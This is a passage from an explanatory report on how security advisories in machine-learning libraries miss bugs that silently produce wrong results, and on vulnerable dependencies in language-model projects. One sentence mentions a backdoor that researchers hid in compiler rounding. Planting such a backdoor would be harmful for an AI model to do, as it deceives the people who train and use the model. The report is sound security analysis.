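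TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects to keep its own list of security advisories, which is a likelier reason for much of the gap than TensorFlow's size. It is larger than the others, but has only about twice as much C and C++ code as PyTorch. Lai and colleagues also searched code changes for vulnerabilities that had no official entry, and found 2,154 in TensorFlow and 217 in PyTorch. That search may also have been skewed towards TensorFlow, because the team had tuned its search terms on TensorFlow's advisories. The terms include "crash", "overflow" and "divide by zero", but not "wrong result" or "incorrect output".

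Newer advisories follow the same pattern. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software. It found no new type of coding weakness. The most common weaknesses let attackers run their own code or commands, followed by unsafe handling of files and stored objects, and inputs that use up a machine's resources. None of the ten most common types covers wrong results.

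This does not show that wrong results are rare, because an advisory exists only if someone has classed the bug as a security problem. Shifat and colleagues also selected advisories by terms such as "gpt" and "langchain", so their sample covers applications built on language models better than it covers numerical libraries.

Maintainers have reasons to be cautious about reports of wrong results. TransFuzz found that one PyTorch function gave different gradients before and after compilation. PyTorch's developers first marked the report as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion decided that the compiler's optimisations had caused an acceptable numerical difference. Counting every such difference as a vulnerability would fill the list of vulnerabilities with normal rounding. Some odd behaviour is also deliberate. torchtest2 flagged the language model FNet because it ignores the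 mask that marks padding, but FNet's designers had left the mask out on purpose.

Researchers can answer that a difference acceptable in normal use may still help an attacker, as with the backdoor that Chen and colleagues hid in compiler rounding. But a maintainer cannot remove that risk by fixing one function, because almost any optimisation changes the rounding.

Developers may take a bug seriously even if it has no CVE number. PyTorch's maintainers gave high priority to dozens of silent compiler bugs without necessarily treating them as security problems.

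It makes sense to keep these two judgements separate. A bug that makes a model learn the wrong thing can be serious even if no outsider can trigger it, as with the averaging fault in Transformers when everyone who supplies data is trusted. It becomes a security problem when an outsider can trigger it to their advantage. By that standard, the hidden portrait and the Malheur bug should have received CVE numbers in 2016, whereas the fault that froze Simon's encoder was an ordinary bug.

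### Who should fix shared code

Stevens and colleagues asked whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive, and whether OpenCV should give up speed to handle invalid files that application developers failed to filter out. A fix in the library protects every program that uses it, but an extra check also slows all of those programs down, and the library's developers cannot tell which ones accept files from untrusted sources.

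The fault is often in code that the affected developers did not write. Of Amazon's 61 problems, 27 were in other software that the training frameworks depend on. Different teams release these parts on different schedules, and a framework may require an older version that lacks a fix. Simon could not upgrade PyTorch for a similar reason.

Fixes and warnings may also fail to reach the people who need them. Developers had fixed or received reports of 42 of the 61 problems. Amazon was the first to raise 8 of these. Others had already found the remaining 34, but the versions Amazon tested still had them.

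*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source language model projects. Of those that list the packages they need, 75.8% included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. This figure overstates the danger, because a project may never use the vulnerable part of a package. Only 17.3% of the projects had ever merged a change related to a vulnerability. When projects did update packages, half of the updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release.

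Developers can act on a vulnerability only after someone discloses it. The median vulnerability in these packages went undisclosed for 56.2 months after it first appeared, compared with 39 months in a similar study of Python packages in general.

Library developers are usually best placed to fix a bug, and application developers can reject risky inputs until the fix arrives. This works less well for bugs that only skew results, because tools that warn about unsafe packages rely on lists of known vulnerabilities. A project that stays on an old version may get a warning about a crash but not about a wrong gradient, even if the library's developers fixed both years ago.
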